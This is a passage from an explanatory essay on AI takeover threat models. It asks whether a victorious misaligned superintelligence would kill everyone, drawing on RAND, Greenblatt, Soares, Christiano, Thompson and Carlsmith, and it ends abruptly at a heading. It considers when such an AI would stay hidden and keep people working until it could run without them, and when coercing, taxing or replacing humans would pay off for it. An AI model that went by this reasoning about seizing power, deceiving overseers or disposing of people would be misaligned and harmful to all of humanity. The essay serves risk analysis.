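The difficulty of reaching everyone also makes it harder to argue that an AI would have a motive to kill them all. An AI that is still fighting for control has an urgent reason to kill people who might defeat it, but it may not be able to reach them all. Once it has won, it can reach them, but they are no longer much of a threat, so it would need some other reason to kill them, such as wanting the land and energy they use.

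### Means that nobody has thought of

RAND examined three dangers, but a superintelligence wouldn't have to choose from RAND's list. A physicist in 1900 who listed every weapon they could think of would have left out the atomic bomb, which was built 45 years later. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks technologies nobody has developed yet are plausibly the greatest direct risk of human extinction.

People have also imagined dangers that turned out not to exist. Before the first atomic test in 1945, scientists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculated that it wouldn't. Some people later feared that particle colliders could destroy the Earth, but cosmic rays regularly cause far more energetic collisions without doing so. A superintelligence might find that most ways of killing everyone are impossible too.

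It can be hard to tell whether a technology is possible, as with the advanced nanotechnology on which Yudkowsky's 2008 story depends. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed machines that would build objects by positioning molecules precisely, and might eventually build copies of themselves. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, objected that a machine's "fingers" would be too thick to handle individual atoms, which would also stick to them. Drexler replied that his machines wouldn't have such fingers, and that living cells already build complicated molecules. Smalley answered that the machinery of cells works in water and can't make most of the materials engineers use. They still disagreed in their last published exchange, in 2003. In 2006, a US National Research Council committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such manufacturing might achieve.

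Other sceptics doubt that tiny machines could beat what evolution has already produced. Microbes have been competing for billions of years, so evolution may already have tried most of the ways a tiny machine could kill. Defenders reply that predators had millions of years to evolve better claws and teeth, and people still beat them with guns. That is a good reason to expect that intelligent designers can find weapons that evolution missed. But better weapons don't guarantee extermination, since people with guns still haven't wiped out rats, which are numerous, adaptable and good at hiding.

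Like the chess comparison, the argument from unknown means is hard to test, because ruling out one device doesn't rule out others. The argument is more plausible if the AI has many years and well-equipped laboratories. In a sudden takeover, the AI would have neither, and would probably have to rely on existing technology or what it could develop very quickly. In that case, RAND's list is much more informative.

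### Death as a side effect

A victorious AI could also kill people unintentionally by making the Earth uninhabitable, as *ARCHES* warned. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt writes that industrial expansion might boil the oceans, use up the living world for energy and materials, or kill people who were slightly in the way. In his account, people die this way if the AI doesn't care enough about keeping them alive to give up the resources it would take.

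Industry could kill everyone by overheating the planet. People use about 20 terawatts of energy, nearly all of which ends up as heat, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. The Earth radiates heat at an average temperature of about 255 kelvin, and its radiation increases with the fourth power of temperature. If industry added heat equal to a fraction *h* of the absorbed sunlight, using another energy source such as nuclear fusion, the planet would warm by roughly 255 × ((1 + *h*)^(1/4) − 1) degrees. That is about 6°C if *h* is one-tenth and about 48°C if *h* is 1, which would make almost everywhere unbearable without powerful cooling.

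Going from 20 terawatts to 120,000 takes between twelve and thirteen doublings, or about 440 years at 2 percent growth a year. An automated economy that doubled its energy use every year would get there in less than 13 years. This is only an illustration, since an AI might run on sunlight or build most of its industry in space, partly because its own computers would need cooling. But it shows that an economy could make the Earth uninhabitable without anyone designing a weapon.

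Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, doubts that people would die so passively. He thinks they would fight back, so an AI takeover would probably end either with relatively few deaths or with extinction. People would certainly notice a 6°C rise in temperature, and would probably attack the power plants and factories responsible. For the expansion to continue, the AI would have to defeat them or already have made them powerless. Extinction as a side effect therefore depends on conquest, though the conquest could be gradual.

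It doesn't require the objective of causing extinction, which is RAND's first condition, but it does require the AI to be almost completely indifferent to people. Even on an Earth 48°C hotter, a few thousand people in a well-supplied, cooled shelter could keep the species alive. They would need only a tiny share of the AI's energy, though for as long as the Earth stayed hot.

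## Could the system keep running without people?

If everyone died now, any AI, even a superintelligence, would stop working soon afterwards, because people run the power stations, mend the transmission lines and make the chips. AI Impacts calls killing everyone "suicide" for such a system. RAND lists the ability to carry on without people as one of its four requirements for extinction, and Michael Vermeer adds in Scientific American that the AI would still have work to do after society had begun to collapse.

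In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The self-sufficiency premise requires only slightly less. A system could keep running without growing, but it would still have to replace worn-out chips, which takes the same mines and factories as making extra ones.

### What would fail first?

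The power would probably fail first. With nobody at work, most grids would probably go down within days or weeks, because most power stations need fuel and operators, and storms bring down lines. The backup generators at a data centre usually have only enough diesel for a day or two. Some dams and solar panels would last longer, but chips also need cooling, and they shut down within minutes if they overheat.

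An AI with its own robots and solar panels could get past this stage. It would then have to replace its chips, which AI Impacts expects to last about five to seven years. It could delay this by, for example, running a tenth of its chips at a time and storing the rest. If each chip works for six years and doesn't deteriorate in storage, the supply might last 60 years. But the AI would have only a tenth of its former computing power, and its robots would be wearing out too. A commenter on the AI Impacts essay complained that it overlooks partial solutions of this kind.

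Making new chips is much harder. Only a few companies, spread around the world, can do each step, and much of what their engineers know isn't written down. Cotra discussed this with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026). Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to get the factories working again.

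Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on what those engineers know, because chip factories can't keep up with demand. She adds that an AI might be intelligent enough to work out the missing knowledge by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first. This second reply is good if we assume a superintelligence, but experiments still take time. An advanced chip spends roughly three months in the factory, so an AI that had to see the results of one attempt before starting the next could make only about four attempts a year.

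The chip factories have suppliers of their own, and so do those suppliers. People have to mine very pure quartz, cut timber, climb poles to replace cables and repair the lorries that carry the materials. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and she would like someone to check this by mapping the whole supply chain and to track how the number changes.

### Robots in 2026

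The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) counted a record 5 million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2025, including more than 600,000 installed that year. *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (IFR, 2026) puts China's share at around 2 million. Companies also shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, nearly half of them for transport and logistics.

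Five million robots could replace far fewer than five million workers. Most industrial robots are arms that do one job in one place, and people still set them up and repair them. In 2024 there were 267 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in Western Europe, 204 in North America and 131 in Asia, according to IFR's *Focusing on High-End Precision Manufacturing to Explore New Pathways* (2026). South Korea is far ahead with 1,220, according to I-Connect007, but that is still only about one robot for every eight employees.

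Fanuc, a Japanese company, has used robots to build other robots for more than twenty years, and parts of its factory can reportedly run for weeks with nobody there. But Fanuc buys its chips, metal and electricity from companies that need people. In another post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra observes that output in every major sector of the economy would still fall to zero without human workers. A combine harvester does the work of many farmhands, but if nobody could do any farm work, it would sit unused and everyone would starve.

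General-purpose robots are the most likely replacement for people in jobs that nobody has automated. Cotra believes companies make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but says they aren't very useful yet. Digital Watch's *Robotics industry sets out key trends for 2026* reports that humanoids face pressure to show they are efficient in real workplaces. Robots can already dance, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Picking up something fragile is harder for them because it takes exactly the right amount of force.

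Cotra suspects that existing robots are held back more by their brains than by their bodies. If so, a superintelligence could do much more with them than people can. Remotely controlled machines are good evidence for this. People have used them to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and have also used them to perform surgery. The machines' hands were cruder than human hands, but they could do skilled work because a person was controlling them.

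Lee is more worried about how long the robots' bodies last. A robot isn't much use if a motor in its elbow fails after a week, while a person can work for decades and a cut finger heals. He also once expected delivery robots, which are little more than boxes on wheels, to be everywhere soon. Six years later, the company that made them had grown a lot, but the robots still weren't everywhere.

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. Both forecasts include the time it takes to develop the AI, which we have assumed already exists. That assumption shortens Cotra's estimate more than Lee's, because most of the delay Lee expects comes from the robots. He expects another 10 to 20 years to pass between the first robot that can do everything a human body can and a hundred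 million of them that are cheap and easy to repair.

### Robots that build robots

Production could speed up enormously if robots did all the work of making robots. A factory's robots could build a second factory and the robots to staff it, and the two factories could then build two more. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought studied this process, which they called an "industrial explosion".

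In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. He uses American government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium. To these he applies the mathematician John von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it puts its output back into production. He finds that the machine-run economy could double its output about once a year. Allowing for the time it takes to build things, it would still double in well under two years.

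Binder doesn't assume any new technology. Today's economy grows slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes, and because there aren't enough workers to staff many more factories. Robots would remove the labor limit. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of someone earning $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Robots and chips are a small part of the economy's output, so it would grow at nearly the same rate even if they cost ten times as much as Binder assumes.

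The first few years would be slower, because hardly any of the necessary robots exist. In Binder's model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Oil would eventually run short, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double. Governments could ban the robots, but Binder expects at least one country to allow them and become much richer than the rest.

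Some people expect far faster growth, citing fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls such comparisons weak evidence, since nobody knows whether they apply to AI. It would be more useful to choose a particular technology and estimate how long a large AI workforce would need to develop it. Epoch AI knows of only one public example, also by Binder, who designed a simple solar power system that robots could double in weeks, though this system would not make chips.

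Binder's estimate is good evidence that an automated economy would grow quickly once it existed. It is much weaker evidence about when one will exist, because he assumes that robots can do every job in the tables.

### Growth from a small base

Suppose an AI has 10,000 robots, along with enough mines, power plants and factories to supply them. Every year the robots build as many robots as there were at the start of the year, and expand everything else to match. If none wore out, after about nine years there would be 5 million, as many as there are industrial robots today. The table shows what happens if they do wear out. The numbers are invented.

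| How long a robot lasts | Share lost each year | Growth per year | Time to reach 5 million | Time to reach 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10 percent | 90 percent | 10 years | 18 years |
| 5 years | 20 percent | 80 percent | 11 years | 20 years |
| 2 years | 50 percent | 50 percent | 15 years | 28 years |
| 1 year | 100 percent | None | Never | Never |

So Lee's worry about repairs matters a lot if robots last only a year or two, but hardly at all if they last five. A superintelligence could probably design a more durable robot elbow, but it would need a factory that could make it.

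The starting figure of 10,000 is the most doubtful number. Nobody knows how small an economy could be and still make advanced chips, but today's chip industry relies on suppliers all over the world. If the smallest workable base had ten million robots, the AI would need twice as many as the world's factories have now, and would have to get them while people were still alive to help build them.

Cotra thinks a superintelligence in a data centre could end its dependence on people by directing laboratory research until it had tiny, partly biological machines that copied themselves from common materials. Lee accepts that a clever enough AI would probably find some way to do without people, but thinks this could take decades. Cotra's scenario depends on advanced nanotechnology, as Yudkowsky's 2008 story did, and the same doubts apply.

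### The last few jobs

Critics of the idea of an industrial explosion often say that machines won't be able to do everything. Binder replies that people whose jobs were automated could do the tasks that were left. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers.

That is a good answer to how fast the economy would grow, but it doesn't help an AI that wants to kill everyone. Suppose robots do everything in a power station except replace a filter that clogs once a month. The station would stop within a month of the last person's death. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of many jobs and hire people for the rest, because that is cheaper than building a robot that can do it all. An economy like that could be many times larger than today's and still be unable to run without people.

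But the AI wouldn't have to do the remaining jobs well. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines can produce anything at all in a sector without people. An AI that replaced filters slowly and broke half of them would be adequate if it had plenty. It would lose a lot of output by killing everyone, but it would survive.

### Why wait?

As long as the system needs people, they can threaten to stop work. In early 1974, a dispute with Britain's coal miners led the government to limit most businesses to three days of electricity a week, although the miners were only a small part of the workforce. The people who run chip factories and power grids would have similar leverage over an AI if they knew they were in a conflict and could agree to act together.

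The system also has a reason to wait. According to AI Impacts, an AI that killed everyone before checking that it could do every job in its supply chain would be risking its future on skills it had never tested. If it did test them, people would notice an AI running a chip factory much more easily than an AI lying about its goals. This is reassuring if the AI has to practise in secret, but companies are trying to automate these jobs anyway, so they may run the tests themselves and welcome success.

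A system that had already taken control could keep people working until it no longer needed them. Lee thinks an AI could run a society through people who wore cameras and earpieces and did as they were told, at least ten years before robots could replace them. He doubts that people would put up with it. But people have been forced to do essential work before. By 1944, Germany had more than seven million foreign workers, most of them there by force. It had soldiers and police to guard them, and an AI would need armed machines or human collaborators to do the same. AI Impacts thinks it would be difficult to control so many skilled people in so many countries. It would be easier for the AI to pay them, as their employers do now.

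An AI that needed human workers wouldn't have to keep everyone alive. If it needed ten million people, and another 90 million to feed and care for them, it could let nearly 99 percent of humanity die. That would be a catastrophe but not extinction, because a hundred million survivors are far more than the species needs to recover. As robots took over more jobs, the AI would need fewer people. Once it needed only a few thousand, it might find enough who were willing to help, and their survival would no longer make humanity's survival likely.

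An AI's dependence on people makes sudden extinction much less likely, but may only postpone a slow one. As the Existential Risk Observatory points out, an AI in permanent control would be in no hurry. A 30-year delay would matter very little to it, but would matter a great deal to people if they could still use the time to regain control.

People might not know when the system could first keep running without them. Cotra expects it to be hard to tell when AI first becomes adequate at research, because nobody would hand the whole job to a system that could barely do it. The same is probably true of power stations and chip factories. As long as human workers made them run better, their owners would have no reason to test whether they could run without them.

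## If it had won, would it have reason to kill everyone?

If the system had defeated its opponents and had robots for every job it needed done, killing everyone would no longer harm it. It would still need a reason to kill them, or to continue doing something that killed them. The three usual reasons are that it would want resources that people use, that people might resist it or build a rival, and that its projects might make the Earth uninhabitable.

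### Resources, rivals and side effects

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people. The AI could burn plants and animals for energy and carry out its other plans slightly faster. The Sun has far more energy, but the AI could use both. Its reason to take the extra energy follows from instrumental convergence, since more energy helps with almost any goal.

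Human bodies are poor fuel, however. Each contains roughly 100,000 kilocalories, so all 8.2 billion together hold about as much energy as the Earth absorbs from sunlight in half a minute. The land, water and sunlight that people depend on are worth much more. An AI that wanted these would cause extinction only if it had no reason to hold back and took so much that nobody had enough left to live on.

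Soares's second argument is that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be strong enough to threaten the first. He thinks killing people would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent this. Instrumental convergence explains why the AI would have reason to stop them, but it could do so without killing them, by dismantling their chip factories and letting them keep their farms. A commenter on Soares's post pointed out that several superintelligent guards for each person would take few resources compared with keeping that person alive. The argument is therefore strongest just after a takeover, before the AI has guards everywhere.

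The argument that people would die from side effects of the AI's activity, such as an overheated planet, doesn't require the AI to see them as a threat. Instrumental convergence explains why the AI's economy would keep growing, but whether the AI would protect anyone from the effects depends on how many resources that would take and how much it cared about people.

### Would a takeover be worth the trouble?

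Grace thinks that for almost every human goal, taking over the universe is too expensive and difficult to be worth considering, even if it would help. Her own example is wanting some good romance. She also imagines an AI that tries to maximise Amazon's market share without seriously breaking the law. In this scenario, people buy huge amounts of stuff, but murdering them all never looks like the AI's best strategy.

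The obvious reply is that a more capable AI has more reason to attempt conquest, because it is less likely to fail. Suppose an AI can get 100 units of whatever it wants by working peacefully and 110 by taking over the world, but gets nothing if it tries and fails. With a 20 percent chance of failure, an attempt is worth 88 on average, so the AI works peacefully. With a 5 percent chance, an attempt is worth 104.5, so it tries to take over.

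Grace agrees that a takeover would probably be easier for an AI than for her. She asks whether it would be so much easier that takeover, a laughable idea for her, would become the AI's best available plan. Nobody has measured how much easier it would be. But people couldn't take over the universe if they tried, and as Yudkowsky says of unambitious people, nobody has ever offered it to them. Their habits are therefore weak evidence about an AI that could take it over.

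Once an AI has won, the effort of conquest is behind it, so Grace's question becomes whether killing people is worth the further effort. For some goals it clearly isn't. An AI whose goal was to have as many people as possible shop at Amazon would lose its customers by killing them. An AI whose goal was to prove theorems could put computers where people now live, and even a small gain might be reason enough to kill them if doing so took almost no effort. Grace's objection is a good reason to doubt that moderately strong systems would attempt a takeover, but a much weaker reason to expect a system that has completed one to spare people.

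### Would it leave a gap for the sunlight?

Yudkowsky disagrees with people who expect a superintelligence to leave the Earth alone because the rest of the solar system is so large. He responds to them in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He imagines a system that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere). The Earth would freeze unless the system left a gap for sunlight to reach it.

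The gap would be tiny. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc with an area of π*R*², where *R* is its radius of 6,371 kilometres. A sphere around the Sun at the Earth's distance, *d*, of 149.6 million kilometres has an area of 4π*d*². The Earth's share of the sunlight is therefore *R*²/(4*d*²), about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion.

Yudkowsky compares expecting a superintelligence to spare Earth's sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford to send it, but that doesn't mean he will. Likewise, a system with no interest in people would lose a little by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth, and would gain nothing.

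This is a sound answer to anyone who relies only on the size of the solar system. It doesn't show that the AI would have no interest in people, which Yudkowsky says needs a separate argument. He also points out that an AI that wanted people alive could sustain them on much less than the Earth's share of sunlight. A human body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, less than a hundred-thousandth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

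Yudkowsky expects that at least one superintelligence would want all the sunlight. If OpenAI built an AI that went off to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. A lazy AI might also build a hard-working one to save itself effort. And if training gives a system a messy collection of a hundred goals, at least one will probably be something that more energy always helps.

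The point about messy goals is also a reason to think a system might spare people. If it has a hundred goals that nobody chose, one of them might concern people. Such a system could use nearly all the sun's light for its other goals and still let enough reach the Earth.

### How much would it have to care?

Paul Christiano makes this case in a reply to Soares. He guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Sparing people would reduce those resources mostly by delaying the AI. The universe is expanding, so an AI that leaves later can reach fewer galaxies. Christiano thinks that keeping the Earth habitable would delay it by more like a month than a year.

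A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year. Christiano observes that people would spend far more than that on many things, including protecting the environment and respecting gods they don't believe in. He knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would make him confident an AI wouldn't care about people even this much.

A little affection can save a species without saving most of its members. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 but about 3 million by 1960, after cars, lorries and tractors had replaced them. As Soares says, the horses that remain are around because some people like them. If an AI cared about people as much as we care about horses, billions might die but humanity would survive.

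Soares doubts that an AI would care about people in the right way. He thinks an AI is moderately likely to care slightly about something like humans, but suspects that it would then build an improved imitation of us, much as people who love nature might redesign it so that animals no longer suffered. *niceness is unnatural* argues that human kindness depends on many details, such as how long our patience lasts and which kinds of cheating bother us. A very different mind would fill in these details differently, and we might not recognise the result as kindness.

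This is a better reason to doubt that an AI would be a good friend than to doubt that it would let people live. It could misunderstand friendship completely and still leave people alone. Another commenter on Soares's post suggested that an AI trained on human culture might learn a general respect for other beings' boundaries. Such an AI wouldn't create humans if there were none, but it would avoid harming those who already exist.

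How much an AI must care about people to spare them also depends on how it weighs them against everything else. A reader of Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research imagines an AI that loses one point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it can use. If it killed all 8.2 billion people, it would lose as many points as it would gain from 8.2 million stars. It would therefore give up a little sunlight, or even the whole Sun, to keep everyone alive.

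The AI could lose much more from a delay. Suppose it can reach ten billion galaxies with a hundred billion stars each, and the delay from sparing people would lose it a billionth of those stars. That is a trillion stars, worth 1,000 trillion points, so it would let everyone die unless it cared more than 100,000 times as much about each person. An AI that set aside a fixed share of its resources for minor interests, as people often do, might spare everyone. Slight concern is therefore enough only if it is of the right kind or the AI would lose very little by sparing people.

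Christiano and Greenblatt also suggest that others, such as aliens it met later, might offer the AI something in return for keeping people alive. They also consider "acausal trade", in which parties who can't communicate cooperate because each can predict what the other would do. For example, a distant civilisation might simulate AIs that believe they have conquered their makers, and reward the ones that spare them. A real conqueror that couldn't tell whether it was in a simulation would then have a reason to spare its makers too. Soares accepts that an AI might sell stored human minds to aliens, but he calls a related theory of cooperation "mumbojumbo". Nobody has any evidence that such trades happen, so they are a weak reason to expect survival.

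Christiano still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 percent. He thinks the most likely cause is war between AI systems. A month's delay matters very little to a system without rivals, but a system at war might lose everything by falling a few days behind. Weaker systems might also kill people to carry out a threat or because they had no other way to control them. Soares expects one system to win so quickly that there would be no long fight over resources. If he is right, deaths from war between AI systems are less likely.

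### Greenblatt's estimates

In his 2025 Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt estimates that a takeover in which misaligned AIs seize effectively all power would kill about half of all people on average and cause extinction about 25 percent of the time.

| Cause | Deaths short of extinction, or including it | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25 percent chance that a large share of people die | 15 percent |
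| AIs that want people dead | 8 percent chance that many people die | 4 percent |
| The takeover itself | About 25 percent of people die on average | 5 percent |

The figures in the last row assume that industrial expansion hasn't already caused extinction. The figure for industrial expansion is low mainly because the AIs might have at least a slight reason to keep people alive. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that they do, and about an 80 percent chance that a slight reason is enough. Multiplying these gives 68 percent, which he rounds to 70. He then raises the chance of survival a little, because the AIs might care a lot or might not want rapid growth.

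A slight reason to spare people might not be enough if the AIs were impatient or were racing each other. They might also never get around to saving people. Greenblatt notes that human organisations are very bad at acting on extremely minor priorities, even ones that would take few resources.

The reader who imagined the points for stars gives no more than a 10 to 15 percent chance that the AIs care even slightly about people. The reader argues that if developers had managed to make an AI care about them in the right way, it probably wouldn't have taken over. This is a strong objection, because a takeover is evidence that alignment has failed.

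Replacing Greenblatt's 85 percent with 15 percent lowers the chance that slight concern saves people from 68 percent to 12 percent. If the rest of his reasoning stayed roughly the same, industrial expansion alone would cause extinction about half the time. The estimate of 25 percent is therefore mostly a judgement about what an AI would care about, which nobody can yet measure.

Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative, and his estimates have changed. In a comment on Soares's post, he first gave a 50 percent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people, and a two-thirds chance that it would then kill everyone, so a takeover would have about a 33 percent chance of causing extinction. He later lowered the first figure to 20 percent. His 2025 notes also use a looser definition of death, which includes rewiring people's brains without their consent, and they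 count only extinctions within 300 years.

### Would a conqueror tax people instead?

People might also survive because they are useful. Salib and Goldstein used a game to show how trade could prevent war between people and an AI that might lose. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) asks whether an AI that can't lose would still have a reason to restrain itself. He describes an AI that wants to make paperclips and doesn't care about people, but needs zinc, all of which people own. He gives people a weaker position in each of four games.

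In the first, people can still punish the AI. It chooses whether to buy or steal the zinc, and if it steals, they choose whether to punish it. If it expects punishment, it buys the zinc. People will punish it only if doing so harms them less than putting up with the theft. For example, they might fine the AI, but they wouldn't cut off its electricity if that also shut down every hospital.

In the second game, the AI is too strong to punish, but it has equally strong rivals. If it takes everything, people move some of their production to a rival that takes less. A patient AI therefore takes only some of the zinc so that people stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". But the rivals might agree to return people who flee. Russia's law code of 1649, for example, let landlords reclaim runaway serfs no matter how long ago they had escaped.

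In the third game, people have nowhere to go, but the AI can still lose by taking too much. People who expect to lose everything have no reason to mine more zinc. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a secure ruler has an "encompassing interest" in the people it taxes. A bandit passing through a village takes everything, but one who plans to stay leaves the villagers enough to plant next year's crops.

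Let *S* be what the AI gets in the first year if it takes everything, *s* what it then gets in each later year, and *T* what it gets each year if it taxes instead. Its discount factor, δ, is how much it values a gain next year compared with the same gain today. Taxing forever is worth *T*/(1 − δ), while taking everything is worth *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). The AI therefore taxes if δ is at least (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*).

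Suppose *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10. The threshold is 60/90, or about 0.67. If δ is 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and taking everything is worth 190, so the AI taxes. If δ is 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and taking everything is worth 110, so it takes everything. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it could live indefinitely. He warns that training AI to care only about the near future, which some researchers hope would make it safer, could make it more destructive.

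In the fourth game, the AI gets only one chance to take anything. People protect themselves by producing only what they need to live, which leaves almost nothing worth stealing. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance. This part of the model draws on economist Peter Leeson's study of bandits in west central Africa in the late precolonial period. If the AI is too impatient to wait for the zinc, it ignores people, who then survive on very little.

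Thompson concludes that the worst outcome in his model, where the AI takes everything people produce, requires three conditions at once: people can't credibly punish the AI, they can't escape from it, and the AI is short-sighted. But none of his four games lets the AI kill people and replace them with machines.

### When machines use the land better

Thompson ranks *s* below *T*, meaning an AI that takes everything always earns less afterwards than one that taxes. He and Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* both defend the value of human work with comparative advantage, the principle behind Salib and Goldstein's example of the lawyer and the accountant.

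The principle helps people if the AI is short of computing power, but not if it wants their land or energy. As Yudkowsky points out in the MIRI essay, Europeans could have traded peacefully with Native Americans and left them their land, but the land was often worth more to the Europeans than the trade.

The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. Solar panels covering that area could supply roughly 20 kilowatts on average, which is 200 times what a human body uses and enough to run dozens of robots. Once the AI had covered the deserts with panels and needed farmland too, feeding a person would be worthwhile only if their work was more useful to the AI than those 20 kilowatts.

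The earlier example changes if the AI can replace people. Suppose it can take everything in the first year, worth 100, spend 200 clearing the land and building machines, and earn 60 every year after that. Replacing people is then worth 100 − 200 + 60δ/(1 − δ). All the numbers are invented.

| Discount factor | Tax people | Take everything | Replace people | The AI's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
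| 0.5 | 80 | 110 | −40 | Take everything |
| 0.8 | 200 | 140 | 140 | Tax people |
| 0.9 | 400 | 190 | 440 | Replace people |
| 0.99 | 4,000 | 1,090 | 5,840 | Replace people |

A patient AI has less reason to steal from people but more reason to replace them, because it is willing to pay for machines that take years to recover their cost. If the machines earned only 35 a year, less than the tax, the AI would never replace people. So the most important question is whether machines can earn more from the land than people pay in tax, and Thompson's three conditions don't cover it.

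In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, many landowners in the Scottish Highlands evicted their tenants because sheep farmers would pay more for the land. The landowners had a lasting interest in the income from their estates, which was why they wanted the tenants gone. Most of the tenants survived because they could move to the coast, the cities or Canada, but people evicted from the whole Earth would have nowhere to go.

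Even if human work kept some value, it might not pay enough to live on. *on comparative advantage and agi* points out that about a billion people in Africa can't afford a healthy diet today. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* quotes the economist Noah Smith, who accepts that the owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford food. He expects most governments to prevent this, but they would no longer be able to after a takeover.

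Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people. He suggests that people could pay it to limit the damage it does, and that they would be willing to pay more to limit worse damage. But they can't pay if they have nothing the AI wants. Trade and taxation can therefore protect people only while the AI gains from keeping them alive. After that, their survival depends on whether the AI cares about them or somebody else pays for their upkeep.

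### Alive but powerless

In nearly all the cases where a victorious AI spares people, it keeps control. Thompson's patient AI taxes people who can't refuse, and he says the same reasoning would apply if it enslaved them. An AI that left a gap in its Dyson sphere could close the gap at any time. The AI would lose very little by sparing people, but it might lose nearly everything it wants by giving them back control of the future. So if it cared slightly about people, that would be a good reason to doubt that it would kill them all, but hardly any reason to expect it to give up power.

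Some people who worry about AI care little about whether a victorious AI would kill everyone. Soares says he hasn't thought about the question in depth because he cares mainly about making the future of the whole universe wonderful, and humanity would lose that future either way. A commenter replied that most people care much more about whether they and their families will die, and that it would be deceptive to tell them they almost certainly will die if that is false.

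Most people could die even if humanity avoided extinction. Greenblatt suggests that an AI with only a slight concern for humanity might boil the oceans and keep people alive in a shelter. If the shelter held 10,000 people, about one person in 820,000 would survive.

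## What probability do the premises give when combined?

A person could find each of the six premises fairly convincing and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion, because the argument needs all of them. To find the chance that all six hold, we multiply the probability of the first premise by the probability of each later one, assuming the premises before it are true.

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of rain tomorrow, and an 80 percent chance that a cricket club will cancel its match if it rains. The chance of both is 0.3 × 0.8, or 24 percent. The 80 percent is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another is true. The overall chance of a cancellation, whether or not it rains, might be only 30 percent. Multiplying 0.3 by that figure instead would give 9 percent, which is far too low.

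### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) multiplies six conditional probabilities to estimate the chance that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The argument concerns systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from power, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or persuasion.

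| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at a reasonable cost | 65 percent | 65 percent |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80 percent | 52 percent |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40 percent | 21 percent |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65 percent | 14 percent |
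| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40 percent | 5.4 percent |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95 percent | 5.1 percent |

Carlsmith was very unsure of these numbers. His low and high guesses for the premises gave combined probabilities from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

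The original numbers date from 2021, when AI agents could do very little, so 65 percent for the first premise is probably too low today. Raising the first two premises to 100 percent and leaving the others unchanged would give a combined probability of about 10 percent.

We have assumed a misaligned superintelligence, which more or less grants Carlsmith's first three premises. His probabilities for the other three multiply to about 25 percent. That is only a rough guide to our question, because the systems he considers could be much weaker than a superintelligence.

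The fifth premise is that harmful power-seeking would lead to the disempowerment of all humanity. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, but it is still far less severe than humanity losing control of the world. Carlsmith expects people to respond to smaller disasters by recalling products, passing laws and perhaps agreeing on international bans. People have held back from some technologies before, including human cloning.

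But he thinks the response could fail if AI improves very quickly, or if safe systems cost more or do less than dangerous ones. Like Christiano, he also thinks misaligned systems might behave well until a crisis gives them an opportunity.

That one premise roughly covers what we call superiority, access and failed opposition. His argument has no premise for lethality or self-sufficiency because it ends at disempowerment. He lists extinction as one way to disempower people, but says an AI might gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services. His 5 percent estimate therefore includes futures in which everyone lives. If a quarter of takeovers ended in extinction, as Greenblatt guessed, that estimate would imply a probability of extinction slightly above 1 percent.

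### Six premises at 80 percent each

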